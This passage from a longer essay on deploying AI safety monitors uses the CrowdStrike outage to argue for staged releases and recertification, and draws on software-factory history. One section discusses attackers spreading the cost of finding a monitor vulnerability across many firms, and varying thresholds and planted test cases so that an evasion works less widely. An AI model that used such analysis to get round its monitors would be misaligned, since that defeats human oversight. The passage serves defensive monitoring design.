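During the CrowdStrike outage, withdrawing the faulty file protected only machines that hadn't yet received it. Someone had to go to each of the other computers and repair it by hand, according to Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. They used internet scans to look for disrupted services at 2,232 US hospitals and found them at 759 (34%). Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 had a direct role in patient care, such as access to health records or scans. Most services came back within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than 48 hours.

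The timing makes it very likely that the update caused most of these disruptions, though the scans can't prove that it caused all of them. One of the two scanning methods recorded 128 outages that day, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks.

### What a staged release would have changed

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the monitor's code in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The July file was a content update, which went to all customers at once so that they could respond quickly to new attacks.

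If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If it had started with its own Windows machines, the fault would probably never have reached a customer. The company has since introduced staged release for content updates and lets customers decide when to install them.

Staging an update delays it for some customers. With four stages an hour apart, the last customers get a new pattern three hours after the first. If the update blocks an attack that is already spreading, they could be attacked while they wait, and the operator will be tempted to skip the stages. But a rushed update is more likely to contain a mistake, so even an emergency release should go to a few of the company's own machines first.

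Staging works best for obvious faults, such as crashes. If an update to the bank's monitor made it approve every run, the first stage would show no crashes or false alarms, so the bank would need planted test cases in each stage to notice the fault. With ten agents, the bank could first update the monitor for one of the less risky ones, run 20 planted cases, and continue only if the monitor still caught most of them.

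The outage also shows how hard it is to certify a product that keeps changing. Each new version of Falcon's code goes through Microsoft's certification tests with the content files available at the time. CrowdStrike released the version involved on 28 February 2024, then sent out new files for this type of pattern in March, April and July. The certified code had not changed when it crashed. A car inspector can usually assume that the engine's design hasn't changed in the past month, but an auditor who approves an AI monitor needs to record its model, instructions and threshold, and check again when any of them changes.

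The monitor's position in the kernel made the damage worse. A kernel monitor can cover more of a machine's activity than one anywhere else, but a serious error in it can stop the machine. An error in a gateway would have stopped the traffic through it but left the computers running. AgentSight's kernel programs are safety-checked, which reduces the risk that an error stops the machine.

### Attackers can share costs too

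CrowdStrike's fault was an accident, as a crack in a bolt is. Factory statistics assume that nobody is looking for the weakest bolt, but attackers do look for weaknesses in software, and a tool that everyone uses is worth the effort.

Anthropic's red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on its system with the probe and found one serious vulnerability. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, that work would cost about $174,000. An attacker who can use the method against only one bank has to recover all of it there. If 1,000 firms use the same monitor with the same settings, the cost falls to about $174 per target. Free copying thus spreads the attacker's fixed cost as well as the developer's.

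An attack on one supplier can also affect everyone who depends on it. Tully and colleagues cite the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which served a large share of US healthcare providers, as an example of one failure causing nationwide disruption.

Using a different monitor in every firm would remove the shared weakness, but each firm would have to find and fix the faults in its own monitor, and most would do it worse than a specialist. The maker of a shared tool can also send a repair to everyone at once. A reasonable compromise is to share the software and vary what is easy to vary, such as the thresholds, the selection of runs for a second reading and the planted test cases. Attackers then can't assume that a method that works at one bank will go unnoticed at the next.

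### Have software factories ever worked?

People have argued for treating software as an industrial product since at least 1968, when Doug McIlroy of Bell Telephone Laboratories complained at a NATO conference that programmers were "crofters" while hardware makers were industrialists. His talk, McIlroy (1969), *Mass Produced Software Components*, calls for a catalogue of standard parts. Bell had about 100 general-purpose computers from a dozen manufacturers, and programmers rewrote much the same supporting software for each.

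McIlroy knew that copying software was trivial. By mass production he meant offering many models of a part, so that unneeded features don't burden users. In his example, a sine function with ten levels of precision, two number representations, five input ranges and three levels of error checking has 10 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 300 versions. Writing them one at a time would bankrupt the supplier, so most would have to come from a few general designs with adjustable settings.

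A monitoring vendor could do the same. By combining four sets of rules, three places to attach and three levels of running cost, it could offer 36 monitors from one body of code. McIlroy expected such a business to need outside money at first, probably from government, because a small catalogue is of little use. Something similar has happened with the evaluation framework Inspect, which a British government institute built.

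Much of McIlroy's vision came true. His later work on Unix put the idea of components into practice, according to The Register (2008). Programmers now routinely build on other people's code. *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* contrasts the great success of packaged software with large one-off systems, some of which still have the problems that worried attendees at the 1968 conference.

Japanese companies went further and organised programming itself like a factory. In *Japan's Software Factories* (1991), Cusumano studied Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Fujitsu, which standardised their methods and tools, tracked faults closely and reused code. About half of the code that Toshiba's Fuchu factory delivered in the mid-1980s was reused. The factory made control systems for plants such as power stations, and these systems were similar to one another. That similarity probably explains part of the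 reuse, which is a reason not to expect as much from a firm whose projects have little in common.

Lean production, which grew out of Toyota's methods, has also influenced software. Its central ideas are to work in small batches and to stop as soon as a fault appears. In software, this means releasing small changes often, with automatic tests that block faulty ones. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports, from surveys of thousands of professionals, that the teams that release most often also have fewer failed changes. The data are self-reported, and good teams may release often because they make few mistakes. But small releases could plausibly reduce failures, since a fault is easier to find in a change of ten lines than in one of ten thousand. CrowdStrike's file was a small change released quickly, so small batches help only if something blocks the faulty ones.

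Brooks (1987) gave the best-known argument against expecting too much from better tools. *No Silver Bullet* separates the accidental difficulties of programming, such as awkward tools, from the essential difficulty of deciding exactly what the program should do. Better tools reduce only the accidental difficulties. Even removing these entirely would make programmers ten times as productive only if they took up at least nine-tenths of the work, and Brooks thought they took up much less.

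The bank's installation supports his view. Of its 300 hours, 80 are for connecting work and 220 are for describing how the bank opens accounts and what would count as a mistake. Removing all the connecting work would make the job about 1.4 times as fast. For a tenfold gain, connecting work would have to take up 270 of the 300 hours.

Brooks saw one way around the difficulty, which was to buy software instead of writing it. This works when the same decisions suit many buyers. A probe that detects questions about weapons can serve every customer of a model, because the forbidden answers are the same for all of them. Similarly, if the firm with fifty agents uses them all to answer customers' questions about different products, one set of rules and test cases could cover most of them. If the agents do fifty unrelated jobs, someone has to define what counts as a mistake for each one.
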